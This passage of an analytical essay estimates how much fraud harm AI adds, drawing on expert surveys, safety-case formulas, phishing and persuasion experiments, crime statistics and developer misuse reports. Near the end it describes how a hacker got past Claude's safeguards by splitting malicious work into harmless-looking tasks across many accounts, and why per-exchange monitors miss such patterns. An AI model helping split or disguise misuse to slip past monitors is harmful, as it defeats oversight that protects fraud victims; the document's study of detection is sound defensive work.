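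| 5. Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of a society, or of truth and trust worldwide |

The question doesn't specify whether to count the harm from a single incident or the total from five years of fraud, so experts may have read it differently. It also covers all harm from AI-related fraud, including harm that criminals would have caused without AI.

No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a trial of the survey, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the gap because a sixth level would have made the survey more demanding. A harm that costs between $2 billion and $20 billion a year would fall into the gap when added up over five years, as Harm B does at $25 billion.

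False or misleading information had the fifth-highest average severity, at 3.44 out of 5. Experts gave it a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophic harm (uncertainty range 8.9 to 18.1 percent). The four risks above it had only slightly higher average severity, at most 3.49, but their chances of catastrophic harm ranged from 16.6 to 21.5 percent. The experts evidently expected false information to do serious damage even if it never caused a catastrophe. The category covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality were separate risks, and about 22 percent of the panel put each among their top three concerns.

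Fraud ranked outside the top five both for average severity and for how often experts named it a top concern. The experts still gave every risk on the list, including fraud, at least a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical measures.

The frauds (Harm B) would rank first by average severity, but the grid attack (Harm A) would rank first by chance of catastrophe. The grid attack has about a 5 percent chance of happening within five years, so its average severity on this scale would be only 1.2. An expert who put the frauds at level 4, the nearest level below the gap, would give them an average severity of 4 and no chance of catastrophe. Neither figure can replace an estimate in dollars, since each step up the scale can mean a loss a hundred times larger.

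The percentages are averages of personal beliefs. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The survey is decent evidence that specialists take diffuse harms seriously, but it provides little information about the size of the yearly totals.

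### Safety cases stated in expected yearly harm

An estimate affects a developer's decisions only if there is a limit to compare it with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In one example, the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

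This kind of limit works for Harm A but can fail for Harm B. Suppose the given amount is $1 billion of fraud losses in a year. In the example above, losses would have been $3.2 billion without AI, so the chance of exceeding $1 billion was already practically 100 percent. AI adds $1.8 billion in losses but cannot raise that chance any further. For a harm that occurs every year, the limit has to be an amount, such as dollars lost or people defrauded.

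Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a limit of this kind. They describe a hypothetical developer who argues that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm, which could be deaths or financial damage per year. The developer pays testers to try to get forbidden help from the assistant and records how much time the safeguards cost them. The yearly risk is

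*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* hours of work is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success.

Test results enter through *p*(*t*). If a task takes 40 hours with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add 60 hours, an attacker needs 100 hours with the protected assistant to have the same chance of success. Many would give up before then. The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains the success curve of the unprotected one. This must be a misprint, because the difference could then never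 be positive.)

Suppose there are 50 attempts a year and each success would cost $200 million. With no assistant, the average chance of success is 1 percent and the expected yearly loss is $100 million. An unprotected assistant raises the chance to 5 percent and the loss to $500 million. A protected assistant raises the chance to 1.5 percent and the loss to $150 million, an increase of $50 million a year. The developer releases the protected assistant only if that increase is below the limit, keeps testing afterwards, and responds within a month if the estimate is heading above the limit.

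Clymer and colleagues designed this calculation for large-scale harm, and several of its assumptions don't fit fraud. They count only attempts that take a novice more than two weeks, while a scam call takes minutes. They hold the number of attempts fixed, although increasing that number may be one of AI's main effects on fraud. They also assume that the assistant doesn't change the damage per success. A version for fraud would let *a*, *p* and *D* all change, as in the formula for the AI-attributable share, and would drop the assumption that attempts are independent. The month allowed for a response would also matter more for fraud. Clymer and colleagues note that a month suits attacks that take a long time to prepare, but if AI were adding $1.8 billion of fraud a year, each month of delay would add about $150 million in losses.

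The calculation also covers only one developer. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models that criminals can use interchangeably.

| Models on the market | Yearly fraud losses |
|---|---|
| Neither | $3.2 billion |
| Either one alone | $4.8 billion |
| Both | $5 billion |

Together the models add $1.8 billion. If each developer compares the actual market with one that lacks only its own model, each finds that its model adds $200 million, for a sum of $400 million. If each compares a market that has only its own model with one that has neither, each finds $1.6 billion, for a sum of $3.2 billion. The results add up to the correct total of $1.8 billion only if one developer makes the first comparison and the other makes the second, which they would have to agree to do. Clymer and colleagues allow both comparisons, since they describe the baseline once as a world in which "the AI assistant"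 is not deployed and once as a world with no AI assistant deployed.

A safety case for a shared total would need a joint estimate of the harm with all the models and with none. Developers would have to agree on the population, the period and the baseline, and share what they know about misuse with whoever makes the estimate. A public agency could then set a limit for the total and divide it among the developers, much as Feinberg proposed for pollution. In this example, an equal split would assign $900 million of harm to each developer. The split is only a convention for dividing a limit, because either developer would prevent just $200 million of harm by withdrawing its model alone. Each developer would argue in its safety case that its model stays within its allowance, and the agency would compare the sum of the allowances with its own estimate of the AI-attributable harm each year.

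## Experiments on what AI adds to one scam or one persuasive message

In the formula for the AI-attributable share, *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Researchers can measure part of *p* by sending AI-written messages to some people and human-written messages to others, then comparing how the two groups respond. They can't cause volunteers real losses, so they record a harmless substitute, such as a click on a link.

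### Phishing emails

Most of these trials concern spear phishing, in which the sender tailors an email to its recipient. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 112 people. Between 19 and 28 percent clicked on a link in ordinary phishing emails, 30 to 44 percent in emails written by GPT-4, and 69 to 79 percent in emails that people designed with a set of rules for seeming credible and relevant.

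A year later, AI phishing emails seemed to work as well as those by human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, to four groups. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12 percent clicked. The click rate was 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same rates.

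With about 25 people in each group, the AI's true performance could have been 25 points better or worse than the experts'. The comparison favoured the AI because it researched each recipient and wrote them a separate email, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of the university's regular security training.

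| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0 percent for the first row, which is the rate per email sent and not per email delivered.)

The AI's generic emails did about as well as the human-written ones. When the emails were personalized, the human author, a senior researcher who knew phishing well, did more than twice as well as the AI. Ninety-nine emails is a small sample, but even the low end of the likely range for the human rate, about 17 percent, is well above the AI's rate.

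The paper reports that AI-personalized emails had 2.74 times the click rate of generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4 times. Both figures probably overstate the effect of personalization, because the personalized emails went only to staff who had information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to staff who had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had such information, and about 6 percent of them clicked. On that comparison, personalization multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

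The AI may have done worse here than in the 2024 trial because Czybik and colleagues used small, freely available models that ran on their own computer. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles of the targets. They had also warned the staff to expect phishing. The 10 percent figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a criminal with a better model, especially as neither trial used a model from 2026.

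*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a trial that sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11 percent) clicked on a link, a rate of 4.5 percent per email. Eight of the clicks were on the 91 emails by Meta's models and none were on the 73 by OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, but twelve clicks on differing emails are weak evidence for ranking the models. The trial shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but it doesn't show whether it works better than what criminals sent before, because there were no human-written emails for comparison.

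Other studies ask people what they think of an email instead of recording what they do with it. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, against 3.77 for real phishing emails. That fits with the click rates, but people may not respond to an email even if they find it realistic.

### Long scams and cloned voices

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim by text for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment site. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two new acquaintances every day for a week. One was a person and the other was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers thought both were human. On the seventh day, each acquaintance asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent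 of them and the human persuaded 18 percent. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI on standard questionnaires and sent it most of their messages.

The gap in installations amounts to six people, and the two acquaintances recommended different apps. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who had far less practice than a professional scammer and less reason to try hard. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. We can reasonably conclude that an AI can keep up its side of such a friendship for a week, but the size of its advantage over a real scammer is still unknown.

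AI voice clones appear to sound much more like the person they copy than people with similar voices do. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median participant said yes 83 percent of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, compared with 100 percent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 percent for two people with similar voices.

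A phone scam differs from this test in ways that could make a clone more or less convincing. Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* heard only voices they didn't know, and the researchers caution that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original speaker well. But a frightened grandparent on a bad line has no second clip to compare. Callers could also pose as relatives in trouble before cloning existed. Neither study measured how much more often people pay when they hear a clone than when they hear an impostor's own voice, which we would need to know to find out what cloning adds.

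### Persuasion in conversation

The largest experiments concern persuasion, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* no longer tracks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four of them, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The AI systems ranged from ChatGPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

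| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points, so the AI's advantage is clear in every row. The humans had good reason to try, since the best could win £1,000, though random members of the public had a £10 bonus instead. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

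The fourth experiment tested whether people would give away money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly failed to notice them. This is worrying for fraud because scammers can invent as many claims as they like.

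Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for claims about public opinion but much less for fraud, since a scammer needs the effect to last only until the victim pays.

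It is harder to say how far these results apply to scams. The participants were in a paid study, typically stayed in the policy conversations for 14 minutes, and could lose at most £1. People guard their savings more carefully, so the threefold advantage in donations doesn't mean that fraud would increase threefold.

### Better attempts and cheaper attempts

AI can raise a yearly total by making each attempt more likely to succeed, or by making attempts so cheap that criminals make more of them. In the 2024 phishing trial, the AI and the experts had the same click rate, so any advantage the AI had came from making attempts cheaper. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one target and write a personal email by hand, while their AI tool did both for about four cents.

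They then estimated profits, assuming that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a theft and that a theft brings in $136. On those assumptions, an email is worth about $1.73 to the criminal whether an expert or the AI writes it, so the difference in profit comes entirely from the cost of producing it. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, an expert who spends half an hour on an email loses about $1. The AI's email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of someone's time, and makes a profit of $1.58.

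The dollar figures are unreliable. The 2.35 percent comes from legitimate online marketing, and the estimate leaves out the work of turning a click into money. It also counts half an hour of expert time per recipient, although in the trial the experts sent one email to about 25 people. Split among those people, the experts' time would have cost 11 cents per recipient, and their profit would have been about $80 an hour, not far below the AI's $95. Cheap writing is therefore a large advantage only when each target needs a different email. Heiding and colleagues expect that with large and varied groups, and they estimate that a criminal would need to email about 10,000 people to recover the cost of building the tool.

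In the German trial, the two mechanisms work against each other because the AI's emails were worse than the human's but much cheaper. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, which would cost 64 cents at the same Russian wage. The table shows what a criminal could get for $120, which is roughly what Czybik and colleagues estimate they spent on 4,010 AI emails.

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
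| Cost per email | $0.03 | $0.64 |
| Emails for $120 | 4,000 | 188 |
| Click rate | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| Clicks for $120 | About 416 | About 45 |

For the same money, the AI sends 21 times as many emails. Each is less than half as likely to get a click, so the AI gets nine times as many clicks in total.

The comparison changes if the criminal was already sending generic emails in bulk. Those cost almost nothing, so AI can hardly make them cheaper. Switching to AI-personalized emails with the same list of addresses would raise clicks by a factor of about 1.8, entirely because the emails would be better. AI therefore mostly adds volume to fraud that used to take skilled labour, while mostly improving the quality of fraud that was already automated.

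Romance-baiting takes a lot of labour, but by 2025 AI was not clearly cheaper than human workers. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff did the early, scripted chatting that an AI could take over. Yet insiders said forced labour still cost less than paying for AI by use. That could change quickly as AI prices fall or as police raid more compounds.

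Hackenburg and colleagues do not report what their AI conversations cost. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation, but they set that rate for an experiment, so it is a poor guide to ordinary wages. Their results suggest that the two mechanisms overlap, because the speed that made the AI more persuasive would also let it talk to many more people at once.

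### From one attempt to a yearly total

In every one of these trials, the researchers chose how many attempts to make, whereas criminals choose for themselves. A ninefold fall in the cost of a click would not necessarily lead to nine times as much fraud, because something else may limit criminals. According to Gressel and colleagues, scam operations hand a victim who is ready to invest to a senior specialist, and insiders considered that stage too important to automate. A gang with more willing victims than its specialists can handle would gain little from finding more.

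Trials also remove some of the obstacles that criminals face. The German university set its spam filter to let the researchers' emails through. This may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only 1 of the 3,949 emails in a test. Filters could still have blocked the campaign once someone noticed that it reused sender names. Moderation tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI correctly identified none of the 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues gave them, since friendly chat looks harmless. Banks can also block a payment later, so a trial that stops at the click can count a scam as successful even if the victim would have lost no money. One of the older Californians who clicked, a retired physician of 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

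People may also grow wary. At the German university, emails about resetting a password had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 percent in 2024 and 4.1 percent in the later trial. The staff may have learned to recognize these emails, although holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. Personalized emails still got clicks from one in ten of the same staff, a week or more after a warning. The campaign lasted only two weeks, so it doesn't show whether personalized emails would keep working on people who had already seen several.

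## What crime statistics and victim surveys show about fraud

Unlike experiments, crime statistics record money that people actually lost, but they seldom record how the criminal wrote the message or made the call. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has collected complaints about online crime in the United States since 2000, and it now also counts the complaints that mention AI.

### AI in complaints to the FBI

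The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and $20.877 billion in losses, or about $20,700 per complaint. It labels 22,364 of the complaints (2.2 percent) "AI Related", and these account for $893 million of the losses (4.3 percent). Investment fraud makes up $632 million of that $893 million.

A complaint gets the AI label if it refers to AI, whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used it. The count therefore leaves out victims who didn't notice the AI or didn't mention it. Fraudulent business email cost victims $3 billion in 2025, and AI that writes fluent emails should make this crime easier. But only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about it mention AI, probably because a clerk who pays a false invoice can't tell who or what wrote the request. Victims lost $632 million in investment fraud complaints that mention AI, compared with $8.6 billion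 in all investment fraud, and the FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved.

The label can also include cases where the criminal used no AI. Someone who puts their savings into a fake "AI trading" platform will naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if people wrote every message and the only AI was in the sales pitch. The FBI doesn't say how many complaints are like this. Investment fraud, where it could easily happen, makes up at least 19 percent of the AI-related complaints but only about 7 percent of all complaints. (I say "at least" because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364.)

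Complaints that mention AI involve larger losses on average than other complaints, mostly because so many of them concern investment fraud. Among complaints about the same type of crime, those that mention AI do not consistently involve larger losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,000 | $119,000 |
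| Fraudulent business email | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| All types | 22,364 | $40,000 | $21,000 |

The FBI recorded only a little over $5 million in reported losses in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Either the crime is rarer than its publicity suggests or most victims don't report it, and we can't determine which from complaints alone.

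### One complaint and a year's total

The average AI-related complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, or about 1/25,000 of the $1 billion limit that California's law applies to a single incident. The losses from all such complaints over the year add up to 89 percent of that amount.

The $893 million total doesn't mean that AI-related fraud nearly meets California's definition of a catastrophe, because it combines thousands of separate crimes by unrelated criminals, who used different companies' models or none. It includes losses that would have happened without AI and excludes unreported losses. At the 2025 rate, the total would pass $1 billion after about thirteen and a half months, so the comparison also depends on the period chosen.

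Even the $40,000 isn't typical. About a third of the AI-related complaints also mention cryptocurrency, and those average $86,000, while the rest average $16,000.

### Reported losses and surveyed losses

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, collects reports of scams of all kinds, including offline ones. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, gives totals of 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, notes that the FTC's data overlap with the FBI's, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

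Surveys find far more victims than crime statistics do. Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults in January and February 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026), a report commissioned by the Stop Scams Alliance, an industry coalition. About 6 percent said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025.

| Source | Who is counted | Number | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | People and businesses that complained about internet crime | 1 million complaints | $20.9 billion |
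| FTC | Consumers who reported a scam, with or without a loss | 3 million reports | $15.9 billion |
| Gallup | Adults who say a scammer deceived them into losing money | 15 million people | $68 billion |

Gallup estimated national losses by multiplying the share of adults who were victims by the adult population and by the victims' average loss of $4,371. The average is the least reliable part of the estimate because a few large losses dominate it. In *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, Ash (2026) reports that 56 percent of the scams cost $500 or less. Each respondent represents roughly 52,000 adults, so one person who lost $100,000 adds about $5 billion to the national estimate. Gallup gives the estimate a 95 percent confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion.

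That interval doesn't account for every source of error. Gallup asked only about each household's most expensive scam and left out children, which makes the total too low. People may also have inflated the total by misremembering an earlier scam as having happened in 2025, or by calling a disappointing purchase a scam. The figure also counts money that victims later got back, though two-thirds recovered nothing.

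Most of the gap between the survey and the official totals comes from underreporting. Victims reported only 13 percent of the scams in Gallup's survey to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but 55 percent to a bank. Among victims who didn't report to anyone, 75 percent thought reporting wouldn't help them get their money back, and 58 percent were unsure where to report.

People report large losses more often than small ones. Federal agencies received reports of 3 percent of scams under $125, 11 percent of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20 percent of those of $2,000 or more. Large scams account for most of the money, so dividing the FTC's $15.9 billion in reported losses by 20 percent is more reasonable than dividing it by the overall rate of 13 percent. This gives a total of about $80 billion instead of $122 billion. Gallup's estimate is close to the lower figure, which gives it some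 support, but only 59 respondents had reported to a federal agency, so the reporting rates are imprecise.

Other corrections for unreported losses give much larger totals. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate of up to $195.9 billion for 2024, nearly 16 times what people reported that year. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) uses the FBI's complaints to estimate losses of $148.2 billion, $6.3 billion of it AI-enabled. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. Applying the same multiplier to AI-related losses as to all others accounts for victims who never complained, but it doesn't correct errors in which losses were labeled AI-related.

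Estimates of how many people have been defrauded depend as much on how fraud is defined as on whether victims report it. In Gallup's survey, 24 percent of adults said they had personally been scammed at some time in their adult life. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes a poll that found about 30 percent, including people who had lost personal information but no money. AARP (2026) found 38 percent when it asked about stolen money or the fraudulent use of sensitive information.

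The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, but 46 percent of respondents from affected households reported at least moderate financial hardship, and 73 percent said the scam had harmed their mental health or wellbeing.

### AI in 12 percent of scams

Gallup asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12 percent of respondents from affected households said yes, about five times the share of FBI complaints that mention AI. The two groups differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Gallup asked about AI directly, and people think of it more often when asked than when describing a crime in their own words.

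The 12 percent figure represents fewer than 60 people, and with sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 9 and 15 percent. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether the scammer had used AI, which Gallup warns can be hard to detect. Some victims may have missed it, and others could as easily have mistaken an ordinary fake photograph for a deepfake.

Even if exactly 12 percent of scams used AI, their share of losses could be higher or lower. It depends on how much the average AI scam costs victims compared with the average scam without AI, which Gallup does not report.

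| Average loss in AI scams, compared with other scams | AI scams' share of losses | Amount out of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 3% | $2 billion |
| The same | 12% | $8 billion |
| Twice as much | 21% | $15 billion |
| Four times as much | 35% | $24 billion |

The average loss in AI-related complaints to the FBI is about twice the average in other complaints. If the same were true of the scams in Gallup's survey, AI scams would have cost about $15 billion. But the FBI's ratio is based only on people who chose to complain, and it reflects the many investment frauds labeled as AI-related.

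These amounts are all losses in scams that involved AI, so the part that AI caused is smaller. Scams involving AI probably cost Americans more than $1 billion in 2025, but none of these sources show whether AI caused most of that loss or very little of it.

### Fraud before and after ChatGPT

Losses reported to the FBI were rising long before criminals could use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022. Reported losses grew from about $18 million in 2001 to about $1 billion in 2015 and $4.2 billion in 2020.

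| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

In percentage terms, fraud losses grew faster in the two years before ChatGPT than in any year since. This is decent evidence against the claim that generative AI started the rise in fraud. It is much weaker evidence that AI has added nothing, because we don't know how fast losses would have grown without it.

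Losses in 2025 were either above or below the earlier trend, depending on how that trend is projected. Between 2020 and 2022, losses grew by about $3 billion a year. If that had continued, they would have reached $19.5 billion in 2025, which is $1.4 billion below the actual figure. Measured as a percentage, losses grew by about 57 percent a year over the same period. At that rate they would have reached nearly $40 billion, which is almost $19 billion above the actual figure. An analyst who attributes the difference to AI could conclude either that it caused $1.4 billion of fraud or that it prevented almost $19 billion.

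### Other explanations for the rise

Victims' greater willingness to report may explain part of the rise in reported losses, but it can't explain all of it. Complaints to the FBI rose by only 27 percent between 2020 and 2025, while the average reported loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. In 2024, losses reported to the FTC rose by 25 percent while the number of reports stayed stable, and the share of people reporting a scam who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent. Victims of large scams might still have become more willing to report while others became less willing. A survey repeated every year with the same questions would show whether this happened, but Gallup's estimate covers only 2025.

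If AI mainly lets criminals make many more attempts, we would expect many more victims. But the number of complaints has grown slowly while average losses have risen, which fits larger frauds better than more numerous ones. However, people seldom report small losses, so many small scams could be happening without showing up much in these records.

Cryptocurrency helps explain why fraud losses are so high, because it gives criminals a fast way to take large sums that banks can't easily recall. Complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion of the losses in 2025, or 54 percent. But it can't explain all of the latest increase, because those losses rose by 22 percent in a year while losses without cryptocurrency rose by about 30 percent.

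Organized scam centres are another likely cause. The FBI says that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia, using victims of trafficking as forced labour, run most cryptocurrency investment scams, which took $7.2 billion from Americans in 2025. Complaints about these scams rose by about 20,000, or 48 percent, in a year. Some of the increase may come from the FBI's efforts to contact victims, but that programme has notified only a little over 8,000 people since 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The centres could have grown by acquiring more workers, since insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour still cost less than AI. They could also have grown because AI made each worker more productive.

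Social media has made victims easier to find as well. The FTC's *Data Spotlight* (2026) reports that losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020. Part of that growth predates ChatGPT, but some of it may involve AI-generated advertisements, so the effects of social media and AI are hard to separate here too.

Australians had access to the same AI tools, but their recorded scam losses fell. The National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body that combines reports from several sources, recorded losses of about A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. This was a fall of about a third, while losses reported to the FBI rose by 61 percent over the same two years. AI may still have made fraud in Australia higher than it would otherwise have been. But the contrast shows that recorded losses can fall even as AI spreads, and that national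 differences in policing, banking or reporting can outweigh whatever AI adds.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

Investigators could take a random sample of fraud cases, including those that victims reported only to their bank, and check the saved messages and recordings for signs of AI. If they also recorded how much each victim lost, they could estimate the share of losses in AI scams better than victims' guesses do. Detection of AI would still be imperfect, especially in short texts, and the sample wouldn't show which scams would have failed without AI.

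Records seized from scam centres could help with that second problem. If AI made workers more productive, each should have handled more conversations and defrauded more people after their centre adopted it. Victims per worker should have stayed about the same if the centres grew only by adding workers. Investigators would need to compare centres that adopted AI at different times, because a change in targets or payment methods could also raise victims per worker.

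Researchers could also compare fraud across languages. Before 2022, foreign gangs often wrote poorly in languages that few of their workers spoke, and AI removed much of that obstacle. If AI has contributed a great deal to fraud, fraud from abroad should have grown faster in countries where those languages are spoken than in English-speaking countries with similar use of cryptocurrency and social media. A proper comparison would require victim surveys with the same questions in each country, repeated over several years.

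## What developers' records show about small intrusions and scattered misuse

The victims in Gallup's survey could only guess whether a scammer had used AI. The company that runs an AI system doesn't have to guess, because its servers process every message the system writes. But it usually can't see what happens next, such as whether the recipient sent money. A developer can therefore count the attempts in the formula for the AI-attributable share, but it knows little about how often they succeed or how much each victim loses.

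Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that the company shut down that year. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Anthropic's model Claude. Users had a message quota and paid for more. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, about 2.36 million messages, and at least 25,000 people who chatted with the personas. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nobody could have detected the deception from any one exchange.

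Anthropic gives no figure for losses. If the 25,000 users lost $20 each, the total for the two weeks was $500,000, and if they lost $200 each, it was $5 million. For the total to reach $1 billion, they would have had to lose $40,000 each.

### Finding a pattern in harmless requests

Automated moderation usually judges one exchange at a time. A classifier estimates how likely a request or reply is to break a rule, and the developer looks for accounts with many violations. This doesn't work if every exchange looks innocent. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by clicking on their ads repeatedly. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm. A thousand such requests would each get a low score, and so would the account that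 sent them.

Sumers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, described their solution in February 2025. They had built it for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), although the original may contain hundreds of thousands, plus images. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.
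2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that user's activity. The report describes possible harms and cites typical exchanges.
3. The model assigns the report to a level of harm, using a list of examples. It also has instructions to flag clearly harmful activity that isn't on the list, and in this way it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.
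4. An employee reads the flagged report. If it seems to describe a violation, the employee checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and Anthropic warns or bans the user if they confirm it.

Staff compared summaries from the first step with the original exchanges. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These figures measure only the quality of the summaries. The model could summarize every click correctly and still fail to recognize the click farm in the second step. Sumers and colleagues also measured how well the system identified harmful users, but they don't publish the results. Staff opened the original exchanges only if the report on a user already looked suspicious, so this test may have missed some misuse, such as a click farm that the report described as software testing.

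Misuse is also rare, which makes false alarms a problem even for a good detector. Suppose one account in 10,000 is used for fraud, and a detector catches 99 percent of those accounts but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of a million accounts, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Staff would have to check roughly a hundred accounts for each fraud they found, so a short report on each account helps.

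Reports on single users also miss patterns if criminals spread their work across accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an Iranian hacker who used free accounts in 16 separate organizations to build software for spying on people in Iran. The hacker divided the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the hacker spread the work over smaller sessions. The report also describes a single account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers.

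Another Anthropic system, Clio, groups similar conversations from many users and summarizes each group. Sumers and colleagues present both systems as ways to find misuse, and don't describe using either to estimate the total harm from misuse. Both systems also cover only Anthropic's part of an operation. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and edit profile pictures, and a criminal who runs a freely available model on their own computer may leave no record with any developer.

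### One extortionist, seventeen organizations

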